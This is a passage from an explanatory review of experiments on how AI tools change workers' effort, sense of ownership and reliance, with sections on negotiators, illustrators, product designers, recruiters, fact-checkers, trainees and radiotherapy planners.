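Ma and colleagues then removed the documents and the AI, and participants answered written questions using whatever notes, chats and analyses they had kept. Experienced negotiators had identified points in the case, and coverage measures how many of those points appeared in the answers. Participants rated the other outcomes from 1 to 7.

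| | Reader | Chatbot | AI-Prefilled | Co-Evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, out of 100 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Decision agency | 5.04 | 5.11 | 5.12 | 5.11 |
| Psychological ownership | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |
| Effort of preparing | 6.39 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.17 |

AI helped people prepare, though not dramatically. The three AI groups together covered 3.7 points more than the Reader group, and the two groups with the negotiators' headings covered 2.4 points more than the Chatbot group. Co-Evolving's lead over AI-Prefilled could be due to chance. Without AI, experienced negotiators did better than novices, but with AI the difference was not detectable.

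Decision agency means feeling in control of how the work proceeds. Participants answered questions about whether they had controlled their preparation, whether they could use, revise or ignore suggestions, and whether the system had constrained them. Their answers were practically the same in all four groups. With 800 participants, the study would probably have detected a difference of a third of a point.

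Ownership ratings were lower in every AI group, by 0.4 points with the chatbot and by 0.7 to 0.8 points with the two more structured tools. Participants rated whether the preparation felt like their own work, whether they felt responsible for its content and whether it reflected their own reasoning.

Co-Evolving is the most informative case because its users were by far the most active. Among people who used the assistant, 69% of the Co-Evolving group asked for help with strategy or a possible deal, compared with 35% of the AI-Prefilled group. Co-Evolving users also found preparing less of an effort than AI-Prefilled users, who had a finished analysis to read as well as the documents. Yet they felt no more ownership. The AI had written most of the answers to the questions they chose.

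Being active did not make people sceptical either. Only 2.4% of all messages to the assistants asked the AI to check, correct or defend a claim. The headings didn't include the risks of a proposed deal, and participants who had the headings covered those risks no better than anyone else. A framework like this can guide people towards what it lists without helping them notice what it leaves out.

More than half the people who entered the study dropped out or were excluded, and completion varied from 45% in the Co-Evolving and AI-Prefilled groups to 55% in the Chatbot group. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because people who persisted with a demanding interface may have differed from those who persisted with an easier one. The groups looked similar in age, education and experience, which makes such a difference less likely but doesn't rule it out.

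### Control, contribution and ownership

The experiments are easier to understand if we distinguish control from contribution. Control means deciding what happens, such as which question to ask or which draft to accept, while contribution means supplying the ideas, arguments or words in the result. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that very little control can be enough to make people accept a tool. Ma and colleagues showed that people can feel fully in control and still feel that the work is less their own.

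The story experiment suggests that contribution matters too, and that people can contribute without writing the text. Human Creativity students, who came up with the plot but left all the writing to ChatGPT, were about as proud and satisfied as Copilot students. The experiment cannot prove this, because Human Confirmation took away both control and contribution. Hosanagar and Ahn also did not use an ownership scale, so Human Creativity students may still have felt less ownership than they did when writing alone. One of these students liked shaping the plot but said of the text that "it just didn't have my voice".

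Lower ownership ratings may sometimes simply be accurate, since people should report that an analysis reflects their own reasoning less if an AI wrote most of it. Lower ownership matters little for a document that nobody needs to defend, but a negotiator has to use the preparation to argue face to face with someone who may reject it. Among people with personal goals to carry out, lower ownership was associated with less action two weeks later. It is unknown whether it also makes negotiators less effective, because the participants never negotiated.

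For creative work, the safest tested arrangement is a tool that prompts the writer for an idea and outline before producing any text. Using it took no detectable extra time, and it led to the most varied stories among the three AI-assisted groups. Writers whose style is part of what they sell would probably also need the freedom to rewrite sentences, as in Copilot. For analytical work, Ma and colleagues suggest that the AI could supply an adaptable framework while users select, revise and write its contents.

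Neither experiment tested the reverse split, in which AI supplies the idea and outline and the person writes the text. Wu and colleagues' advice on performance reviews is similar. This split might work well for reviews, because their substance is what the manager knows about the employee. But much of the substance of a short story is in its plot, which ChatGPT's outline would already supply.

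## Illustrators: when extra effort stops paying

The writing experiments mostly measured how people felt about a piece of work after doing it. Skilled workers also have to decide when a piece is good enough to stop, and an AI tool can change that decision even if they like the work as much as before. For *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) recorded illustrators at work to measure how much each extra 15 minutes improved a picture. With an AI image generator, pictures improved very fast at first and then hardly at all, and most of the artists stopped sooner.

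### Two pictures in one day

In August and September 2024, 219 professional and student artists each made two illustrations in one day. Each picture had to illustrate a short passage from a well-known novel, and the artists had up to 150 minutes to make it. Everyone made the first picture without AI. For the second, Chen and colleagues offered 168 randomly chosen artists a text-to-image generator called Tiamat, comparable to Midjourney, and gave them half an hour to learn it. The other 51 worked without AI again, which showed how much practice or tiredness affected a second picture.

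Each artist earned 100 yuan and could win one of eight prizes per round, worth 2,000 to 10,000 yuan. The artists recorded their screens or desks, and the researchers took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes. Art professors and experienced practitioners rated the snapshots and finished pictures from 0 to 100. Each image had at least five judges, who did not know who had made it or whether the artist had used AI. No judge rated two stages of the same picture, so judges could not give credit for progress.

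Most of these artists were early in their careers. Their average age was 23, they had about two years of work experience, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design. More experienced artists might have gained more from the last hour of work. About a fifth of those offered the generator did not use it, and only 146 of the 219 artists supplied usable recordings.

### The quality curve

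Chen and colleagues plotted the average rating against the minutes worked and called the result a quality curve. Its height at any moment shows how good the picture is so far. Its slope shows how much each extra minute of work improves the picture, which economists call the return to effort.

AI users reached an average of 53 points in 15 minutes, a level that took them 60 minutes without AI. Their gains from further work then shrank, becoming statistically indistinguishable from zero by about 60 minutes. Without AI, pictures kept improving measurably until 120 minutes. AI's advantage was no longer statistically significant after 90 minutes, and artists who worked the full 150 minutes got similar ratings with or without it.

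According to the researchers, this happens because the generator immediately adds detail that would take an artist an hour or more to add by hand. The artist's remaining work is fine-tuning and trying other ideas, which often doesn't improve the picture.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the curve might have flattened because the artists who stopped early were different from those who carried on. They found the same pattern when they compared each artist's second picture with the first and looked separately at artists who had stopped early and late in the first round.

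Image generators have improved since 2024, but the gains from later rounds of changes may still be small. *EditRefiner* (2026) describes an automated system that finds and repairs flaws in AI-edited images. Most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds, and it levelled off by the third or fourth, when errors began to build up. No artist took part, so this shows only that asking for another round of changes soon stops helping.

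### Deciding when to stop

Suppose an artist keeps working as long as the next 15 minutes will add at least three points, because they value the time more than a smaller improvement. The ratings in this example are invented, except that both curves reach 53 points at the same times as the real averages did.

| Minutes worked | Quality by hand | Gain by hand | Quality with AI | Gain with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
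| 15 | 20 | 20 | 53 | 53 |
| 30 | 34 | 14 | 58 | 5 |
| 45 | 45 | 11 | 62 | 4 |
| 60 | 53 | 8 | 65 | 3 |
| 75 | 59 | 6 | 67 | 2 |
| 90 | 64 | 5 | 69 | 2 |
| 105 | 68 | 4 | 71 | 2 |
| 120 | 71 | 3 | 72 | 1 |
| 135 | 72 | 1 | 73 | 1 |

An artist working by hand stops after 120 minutes, because another 15 would add only one point, and the finished picture scores 71. With AI, the artist stops after 60 minutes, because another 15 would add only two points, and the picture scores 65. The picture made with AI scores higher for the same amount of time spent, but it ends up worse because the artist stops sooner.

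The artist has still gained by their own standard. They value 15 minutes at about three points, so the hour they saved is worth about 12 points to them, and they gave up only six. A client who pays a fixed fee and wanted the better picture is worse off.

With the same two curves, other artists would produce better work with AI. An impatient artist who wants at least 10 points from each additional 15 minutes would stop at 45 minutes by hand, scoring 45, and at 15 minutes with AI, scoring 53. A perfectionist who keeps working to gain even one point would work for at least 135 minutes either way and finish one point higher with AI. In this example, quality falls for the conscientious artist, whose standard lies between these two.

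Someone checking the output of a tool that is nearly always right faces a similar choice, since another minute of checking rarely finds anything.

### Less time, but similar quality

Access to AI reduced working time by 24 minutes on average. Artists without AI most often worked up to the 150-minute limit, while among those with it, a second cluster stopped at around 60 minutes, roughly where the curve flattened. Among artists offered the generator, 77% spent less time on the second picture than on the first.

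Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance (P = 0.25). Ratings rose for about 64% of the artists and fell for 36%. Most of those whose ratings fell (30% of all the artists) had also worked for less time.

The results don't show that AI made 36% of artists worse, because ratings vary from picture to picture. In the group without AI, an artist's first score only loosely predicted the second (a correlation of 0.43). If only luck had changed between rounds, about half the artists would have scored lower the second time. However, the combination of changes in time and quality differed between the groups with and without AI (P = 0.005), so AI probably led some people to stop early with a weaker picture, though the study doesn't show how many.

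Gong is more pessimistic in *Artists' Dilemma* (2026), an article in the University of Hong Kong's *HKU Bulletin*, arguing that generative AI "encourages people to settle for 'good enough'". The finished pictures give this only limited support, since fewer were rated low and more were rated high when artists used AI. Many employers would be happy with pictures of about the same quality made in 24 fewer minutes. The worry about excellence rests mainly on the flat part of the curve, where the generator gives little help to an artist who wants to turn a good picture into an outstanding one.

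AI also made artists' first scores less predictive of their second. Among those who used it, the correlation was only 0.13. Chen and colleagues suggest that drawing technique mattered less and ideas mattered more. That could make artists who spent years learning to draw feel less competent, though the researchers did not report whether it did.

### Did the artists lose motivation?

Chen and colleagues use "motivation" in an economist's sense. They call a flatter curve a negative effect on motivation because it gives people less reason to continue. Psychologists would want to know whether the artists found the work less interesting, but the study reports no ratings of interest or enjoyment.

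Artists responded to improvement in the same way with and without AI, which is the best evidence against a loss of interest. An artist whose picture had gained 10 points less in the previous 15 minutes was about three percentage points more likely to stop. This figure was the same in both rounds and both groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that the artists' willingness to trade time for quality had not changed, and that AI simply brought them to the stopping point earlier.

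That conclusion is plausible, but the same analysis gives some reason to doubt it. After 15 minutes with no improvement, the estimated chance of stopping was 10% in the first round and 17% once artists had access to AI. In the group without AI, it barely changed, from 11% to 12%. Artists with access to AI may therefore have been more willing to stop, regardless of how much the picture had just improved. The difference could be due to chance, or to imprecise ratings, which make the link between improvement and stopping look weaker than it is. It could also mean that some artists cared less about a picture that a generator had largely made.

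The study therefore provides much stronger evidence of a lower return to effort than of "worse motivation". An employer would need to give bored people more interesting work, but give people who can no longer improve a picture better tools for improving it, or permission to stop.

### Product designers with a fixed target

The illustrators could save time by deciding that a picture was finished. Product designers often have to match a specification, so they save time only if the tool helps them meet it faster. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 product designers and 50 product managers. The researchers work for the design software company Figma, and they tested its tool Figma Make. A user describes a change in words, and the tool produces a working design.

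Participants edited a social media app until it matched a picture of the desired result, and a moderator stopped the clock once it did. Half of the participants in each profession could both use Figma Make and edit by hand, and the other half only edited by hand. The table shows how much time the tool saved, in minutes and seconds, among people who completed each task. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

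| Task | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the app to dark mode | 1:21 slower* | 3:13 saved* |
| Add an item to a settings menu | 1:10 saved* | 4:34 saved |
| Build a comment panel that opens on a click | 7:41 saved | 15:00 saved |
| All three tasks | 7:30 saved | 22:46 saved |

Designers clearly saved time only on the comment panel, where the saving was 26%. That task took them about 24 minutes on average, compared with about eight for each of the others. A skilled designer can probably make a small change by hand in the time it takes to describe it, wait for the result and correct it. Some prompts also failed to produce an editable design, and designers had to repeat them.

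The designers' overall time saving of 17% was barely statistically significant (P = 0.049). A second statistical model estimated the saving at about three minutes, which could be due to chance. Both estimates exclude people who didn't finish. Designers with the tool completed slightly fewer tasks, though that difference could also be due to chance. Product managers, who had less design experience, gained much more. The tool raised their completion rate on the comment panel by 38 percentage points.

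Designers didn't find the tasks any easier with Figma Make, and the experiment didn't measure whether they enjoyed them more. Because the target was fixed, the experiment couldn't show whether designers would have settled for less, as some illustrators apparently did. It also left out deciding what to build, which is part of design work.

### Tools for the last stretch of work

Chen and colleagues call the flattening mathematically inevitable if the time needed to reach true excellence stays fixed, but designers of AI tools can try to shorten that time. If a tool made late corrections quick and precise, the next 15 minutes would add more and the artist would have a reason to continue. This is an inference, since nobody has repeated the illustrators experiment using a tool with better controls.

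Some smaller studies suggest where to start. Typing is a clumsy way to say that a chair should be slightly smaller and further left. *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (Park, George and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 30 designers and design students corrected AI images by typing, drawing on the picture, or both. Drawing made spatial changes faster and clearer and reduced the workload, while words worked well for style and material. Participants rated the combination highest.

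A late correction can also spoil something that was already right. One participant in *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) complained that ChatGPT "sometimes just randomly changes things" when refining an image. In the same study, 11 of 24 participants said a tool with structured options for refinement was easier to control than free-text prompts, but four participants said the tool's images did not always reflect the options they had chosen.

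Sliders that change one property at a time avoid some of these problems, but they may not make people feel in charge. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor in which a user asks for, say, a more dramatic picture, and AI proposes sliders with starting values. The 12 experienced image editors who tried it preferred this to choosing the controls themselves, and they still adjusted the AI's settings substantially. Yet they felt less in control, partly because they couldn't tell why the AI had proposed those controls and values, so a tool could briefly explain each choice.

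### Quality targets and rewards

An employer can also change the stopping point by agreeing on a standard before work begins. If the client in the example insists on 71 points, the artist reaches that in 105 minutes with AI, compared with 120 by hand. That saves 15 minutes rather than an hour, but the picture is no worse. For a routine picture, the employer could set the target at 65 and let the artist stop there without guilt. This works only if someone can judge quality reliably, and Chen and colleagues needed at least five experts per image to do that.

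Rewards can also change how people use AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 400 people to write a short sales pitch for a camera, half of them with GPT-5 Mini. Some competed for a limited number of bonuses for originality, while others earned a bonus by meeting a quality standard. Among those with AI, the typical writer competing on originality took 67% of their phrasing from it, compared with 87% for those working to the standard. The AI users competing on originality also wrote pitches that were more varied but slightly weaker technically. A smaller experiment with short stories showed differences in the same direction, but those in variety could have been due to chance. The bonuses differed in both how competitive they were and what they rewarded, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

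Paying for excellence may cost more once AI makes passable work easy. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, set out the reason in a mathematical model. Careful work always earns the bonus in their model, while passable work earns it only some of the time. The smallest bonus that makes careful work worthwhile is:

**Bonus = (cost of careful work − cost of passable work) / (1 − chance that passable work earns the bonus)**

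Suppose the effort of careful work costs the worker the equivalent of 100 in money, and passable work costs 60. Careful work always earns a bonus, while passable work earns it half the time. The bonus must then be at least 40 / 0.5 = 80 to make careful work worthwhile. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of careful work to 80 and of passable work to 20. Both are easier, but the difference between them has grown to 60, so the bonus must rise to 120. Some employers will decide that this is too expensive and redesign the job around passable work at lower pay. In the model, that can leave both the worker and the employer worse off.

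The model assumes that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. Fahn and colleagues cite the illustrators experiment as part of the evidence for this assumption, so the model does not independently support the experiment's findings. In *The Incentive Reset*, Fahn and Gong (2026) advise employers who want excellence to tie more pay to results that AI cannot replicate.

HKU Bulletin describes a study of 415,906 digital paintings on a trading platform, in which works made with generative AI did not sell for higher prices. The artist's reputation and a radically new visual style mattered most, and AI use was more closely associated with new subjects than with new styles. A freelance illustrator might therefore do better to spend the time saved with AI on developing a style than on polishing the picture.

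Through controlled motivation, bonuses might keep an artist working without making the last hour of work more interesting. If the work itself has become dull, an employer who relies on bonuses may have to keep paying them. Giving the artist more say over the idea and better tools for finishing the piece may reduce the need for bonuses.

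## Recruiters: accurate tools and inattentive users

The illustrators tended to stop once further work no longer improved the picture, and people may stop checking an accurate AI tool for the same reason. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this on professional recruiters. Recruiters with an accurate tool spent much less time on each application than those with a less accurate one, but the evidence that they made worse decisions is weak.

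### Four levels of help

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's maths skills, so every decision had a right answer.

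Some recruiters worked alone, while others had a tool that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. The instructions stated their tool's accuracy. The 75% and 85% tools used prediction algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study, while the 99% tool revealed the answer. Recruiters judged four applications alone, then practised on eight with their tool, learning after each one whether they had been right. The results cover the remaining 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

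| | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool | 99% tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Decisions that matched the tool's | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score weighted by confidence, 1 to 10 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 85% tool spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% tool. But the 85% group spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the paper's title is a little misleading. The weaker tool seems to have made people work harder than usual, while the stronger one left their effort roughly unchanged. The groups did not clearly differ in how many sections of each application they opened.

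The one-point gap in correct decisions between recruiters using the 75% and 85% tools could easily be due to chance (P = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker tool did better only on a score that also counted confidence, and that result was borderline (P = 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the analysis). The score gave 10 points for a correct decision made with extreme confidence and 1 point for a wrong one. It therefore rewards people for knowing when they might be wrong, which is useful, but the actual decision is only whether to interview the applicant.

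Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker tool mainly to experienced recruiters. They made about three more correct decisions per 100 with the 75% tool than without AI, while less experienced recruiters hardly improved. With the 99% tool, experienced recruiters gained less than the others because they overruled it more often. These comparisons divide already small groups, and the paper does not test whether the gains differed by experience. Dell'Acqua also writes in the abstract that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker tool, but that tool's advantage over no AI was no larger in the second half of the task than in the first.

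The experiment measured effort and accuracy rather than motivation. Recruiters did rate whether they had enjoyed the task and felt responsible for the decisions, but the paper doesn't report their answers.

### When overruling the tool makes things worse

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the 85%-accurate tool would have done better without the recruiters. With its advice, they got only 74% of decisions right.

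The averages in the table imply that recruiters with the 85% tool overruled it on about 26 of every 100 applications. The tool was wrong on about eight of those and right on 18. Inattention may explain why these recruiters missed the tool's other seven errors, but they lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice.

By the same calculation, recruiters using the 75% tool would have corrected nearly all of its 25 errors while rejecting about as many correct recommendations. Correcting that many errors seems unlikely for people who got 28% of decisions wrong on their own, so the figure for how often they agreed with the tool may be unreliable.

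Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the stated accuracy. Recruiters were told that the 85% tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% tool had performed "well" and made "some". These words may have affected recruiters as much as the numbers did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

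Removing the recruiters would make sense for a task as narrow as this one, with a tool of known accuracy. But in real hiring, employers usually want more than mathematical ability, they seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and applicants can tailor a CV to score well with an algorithm. An employer may need attentive recruiters even when it can't measure how much they contribute.

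### Why a better AI can reduce effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already described this problem mathematically. In their model, an organisation chooses how capable an AI to use and whether the AI or an employee makes the final decision. The employee then decides how much effort to put into finding a good option. Effort is a burden, so the employee makes it only if finding one is likely to change the outcome.

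If the AI has the final say, the employee's search matters only when the AI finds nothing. If the employee has the final say, a successful search always matters, but the AI's choice is still there to fall back on. The benefit of a successful search is:

**AI has the final say: (1 − E) × b**

**Employee has the final say: (1 − βE) × b**

Here E is the chance that the AI finds the organisation's preferred option, b is what the employee gains from their own preferred option, and β is the share of that gain they would still get from the organisation's preferred option. Suppose b is 10, β is 0.5 and E is 0.8. A successful search is worth 2 to an employee whom the AI can overrule and 6 to one who has the final say. If E rises to 0.9, these values fall to 1 and 5.5. A better AI reduces the incentive to search in both cases, but much more of the incentive remains when the employee has the final say.

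An organisation might therefore let an employee decide even when the AI would choose better, or deliberately use a less capable AI. In the model, though, a better AI is always preferable if the employee's effort depends little on the AI's quality, or if the employee and the organisation want very different things. The organisation should also let the AI decide once it is close to perfect.

Athey and colleagues also consider what they call antagonistic AI, which recommends options the employee dislikes so that the employee works harder to find an alternative. In a hiring example from Stanford's account of the model, a manager who prefers applicants like themselves may read every application more carefully if an unbiased AI keeps recommending other people, but the manager does this in order to discriminate. If the organisation lets the AI overrule the manager, it reduces the bias but also the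 manager's reason to read the applications. Even where the extra effort is useful, it comes from wanting to avoid a bad outcome, which is closer to controlled motivation than to interest in the work.

### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose catching an error is worth 100 to the person checking the AI. Each check takes time and effort they value at 5, and it catches 60% of errors.

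Suppose a person who checks the AI's decisions catches 60% of its errors. If the AI is right 85% of the time, each check has a 15% × 60% = 9% chance of catching an error. That is enough to justify the effort, so the person checks, and joint accuracy is 85% + 9% = 94%. If the AI is right 93% of the time, the chance is only 4.2%, which is not enough to justify the effort. The person stops checking, and joint accuracy falls to 93%.

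| AI accuracy | Value of a check | Does the person check? | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 9.0 | Yes | 94.0% |
| 91% | 5.4 | Yes | 96.4% |
| 93% | 4.2 | No | 93.0% |
| 95% | 3.0 | No | 95.0% |
| 97% | 1.8 | No | 97.0% |

The person stops checking once the AI's accuracy passes about 91.7%, and joint accuracy then falls from 96.7% to 91.7%. An unchecked AI must be more than 94% accurate to beat the 85% accurate AI that a person checks. The paradox disappears completely above about 96.7%, where the AI alone does better than any less accurate AI that a person checks.

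Less accurate final decisions do not necessarily mean a worse result overall. Suppose each remaining error also costs the organisation 100, and it pays for the time spent on checks. Per 100 decisions, the 85% AI leaves six errors and needs 100 checks, which costs 1,100 in total. The 93% AI leaves seven errors and needs no checks, which costs 700. The organisation should prefer the 85% AI only if each error costs it more than 500, the cost of all the checks.

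Even then, it has better options than using a worse AI. With a bonus of 20 for each error caught, a check on the 93% AI would be worth just over its cost of 5, so the person would start checking again. Joint accuracy would rise to 97.2%, and the bonuses would cost only 84 per 100 decisions. Checking the 93% AI would also be worthwhile without any bonus if the tool displayed the relevant evidence next to its recommendation and this cut the cost of a check from 5 to 4.

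Real checkers don't know exactly how often a tool is wrong, and a more accurate tool may leave errors that are harder to spot. The example also assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, which was clearly not true of the recruiters.

### Which cases to give to people

An employer can also avoid asking people to check everything. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans recruited through Prolific each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search online, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model during the 2024 experiment, estimated how likely each statement was to be true without internet access. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about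 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were true.

People made less effort when the AI's prediction was more certain, spending about 40% less time on statements the AI rated 100% likely to be true than on those it rated 50% likely. That makes sense, since there is less left to find out.

People still did worse than the AI on the statements it seemed sure about, because they overruled it too often. They did better than the AI on the uncertain ones, and were right 62% of the time when it gave a probability of 50%.

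Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested them on new participants. The AI decided the clear cases, which it rated either less than about one-third or more than about two-thirds likely to be true, and people decided the rest.

| Who decided | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, shown the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
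| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI on clear cases, people without AI on the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI on clear cases, people shown its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw. Dividing the cases gave the highest accuracy and took less than half the human time. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made no detectable difference, because a probability near 50% gives them little information. The AI's advice does help if people must decide every case. A version with three ratings, like a traffic light, worked about as well as exact probabilities.

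This is evidence against deliberately making an AI less informative. People reduced their effort, but they gained more from the information than they lost by searching less. The researchers contrast this drop in effort, about 10%, with a drop of nearly 40% among the recruiters. The comparison is uneven, though, because the 40% is the difference between the 75% and 85% tools. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent only about 7% less time than those with no AI, and that difference could be due to chance.

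Participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how little weight participants gave the AI would have raised it by 0.1. The participants weren't professional fact-checkers, and skilled workers may make different mistakes. In an earlier study the researchers cite, radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but gave AI advice too little weight.

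A better AI leaves fewer cases for people. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web search replaced GPT-4o. The share of statements going to people would fall from 46% to 14%, and their contribution would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, down from 2.3. These estimates assume people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

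The study doesn't cover how this division affects the job. Someone who sees only uncertain cases has more reason to concentrate, since each decision matters, and may find the work more interesting. But they would often be wrong, which could weaken their sense of competence. They would also lose the easy cases, which give them a rest and show them what a normal case looks like. In hiring, nobody would look at an applicant whom the AI confidently but wrongly rejected. An employer could have people review a random sample of the automated decisions to find such errors.

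In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Moehring also proposed training AI on information that the person isn't already considering. A recruiter who is good at judging work history might then get help with test results instead of a second opinion on the same CV. This would give people a distinct part of the decision, but the fact-checking experiment did not test the proposal.

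### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to keep people attentive is to make them think before they can accept a recommendation, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several versions in *To Trust or to Think*, including one in which people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's.

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with the usual practice of showing a recommendation and an explanation together. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, it helped people do better when a simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions, but they disliked the extra steps. One expert quoted in the article expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate these steps more readily than consumers, who tend to abandon tools that demand mental effort. That is plausible, but a recruiter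 with hundreds of routine applications may behave more like a consumer.

The people who benefited most already enjoyed thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Cognitive forcing therefore did the least for those who were least inclined to think about the AI's advice, and they may be the people an employer worries about most.

*Optimizing Decision-Maker's Intrinsic Motivation for Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Buçinca, 2024) suggests that people disliked cognitive forcing because it relied on outside pressure. Buçinca's later work tries to make people want to think. One system learned which kind of help to give in each situation, based on how much a person likes thinking and whether the aim was a correct answer now or learning for later. People enjoyed the task more with the versions that worked best for them than when they always got a recommendation and an explanation.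 This is promising for intrinsic motivation because it shows that a tool can improve performance without making the work less pleasant.

Less intrusive designs may also help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Some participants got an AI suggestion with only part of the explanation and had to work out the rest themselves, which reduced overreliance. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide whether an explanation is worth reading, and finds that explanations reduce overreliance in some situations. This fits the worked example, in which a person starts checking again once a check takes little enough effort.

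None of these designs addresses the recruiters' more damaging habit of rejecting good advice. Deciding before seeing the tool's recommendation could make that worse, if people become attached to their own answer. Employers should therefore count how often staff reject correct recommendations as well as how often they accept wrong ones. Where the tool is much more accurate than the staff, forcing them to decide first may slow them down and reduce accuracy. It makes more sense where people have information that the tool lacks.

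### Training with a tool that can be wrong

People can only catch a tool's errors if they have learned to recognise them. Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2024), in *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, tested how using AI during training affects this. They asked 102 university students to act as the last worker on a snowshoe assembly line. The students inspected 30 nearly finished snowshoes, six of which had a fault, and completed the ones that passed.

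One group trained without AI. In the full automation group, the AI decided whether each snowshoe had a fault and was always right. In the partial automation group, the AI suggested an answer and the student decided. It missed one of the six faults, and the students knew it wasn't perfectly reliable. The researchers then took the AI away and tested the students on another 30 snowshoes.

Students who had trained with full automation made more mistakes in the test than those who had trained with partial automation (P = 0.022). The gap between full automation and no AI was similar but less certain (P = 0.052). Students who had trained with partial automation were about as accurate as those who had trained without AI, so the AI's suggestions neither helped nor hindered their learning. All three groups took about the same time.

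Judging by the statistics, these results come from only about 33 students, or 11 per group, because the experiment was part of a larger one in which other students went on to different conditions.

The motivation results include nearly all the students. During training, students with partial automation reported more autonomy and more identified regulation (they saw more point in the task) than those with full automation. The partial-automation group did not clearly differ from students without AI on either measure. Intrinsic motivation and the sense of competence were about the same in all three groups. Letting students make the decision may have made inspection feel more worthwhile, but not more enjoyable.

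Engagement is harder to judge. Students' ratings of absorption and energy did not differ clearly between the groups, and neither did their heart rate or breathing. Only their movement differed. It was steadiest with partial automation and most variable with full automation, and Passalacqua and colleagues interpret steady movement as sustained engagement. But students who didn't have to inspect the snowshoes would probably have moved differently however engaged they were.

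Unlike the full AI, the partial AI left the decision to the student and made a mistake. Students may have paid attention because they had a choice, because they knew the AI could be wrong, or both. An experiment with two equally reliable AIs could separate these explanations. This would be useful to know because an employer can leave decisions to trainees without giving them a worse tool.

In the meantime, employers could train people on old cases with known answers, including some that the tool got wrong. For a recruiter, these might be past applicants whose later performance is on record. Trainees would decide each case, then see the tool's recommendation and the outcome, so they could learn when to trust the tool over their own judgment. Mistakes in training would harm nobody, and the employer could keep using its most accurate tool for real applicants. A single training session cannot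 show whether skilled people would lose their skills after months of relying on a tool.

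## Cancer specialists: a year with automated treatment plans

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed radiotherapy staff for 12 months after their hospitals introduced an AI system that drafts radiation plans. Planning became 15% faster. But some staff came to feel their judgement was getting duller, and by month nine several planners said they had become slower at planning without the tool. The study describes in detail how such worries develop, but did not properly test whether anyone had lost skill.

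The 42 participants worked for a hospital system with five sites in North America. They were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they used the tool.

### What the tool took over

Radiotherapy kills tumours with radiation, which also harms healthy tissue. The radiation oncologist is the doctor who guides the patient's care, and the physicist fine-tunes the machines. The dosimetrist works out how to get enough radiation into the tumour while sparing the organs around it. Dosimetrists do most of the treatment planning at many facilities, according to Petragallo, Bardach and colleagues in *Barriers and facilitators to clinical implementation of radiotherapy treatment planning automation*.

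A plan combines many choices, including the energy, angle and shape of each beam. *Parallel/Opposed* (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026) explains that planning by hand involves repeated trial and error. Suppose a tumour lies between the bladder and the bowel. The dosimetrist sets how much each goal matters in the planning software, looks at the resulting dose, and finds that sparing the bladder has sent too much radiation through the bowel. So they change the settings and try again. Several quite different plans may be acceptable, and the best one depends on the patient.

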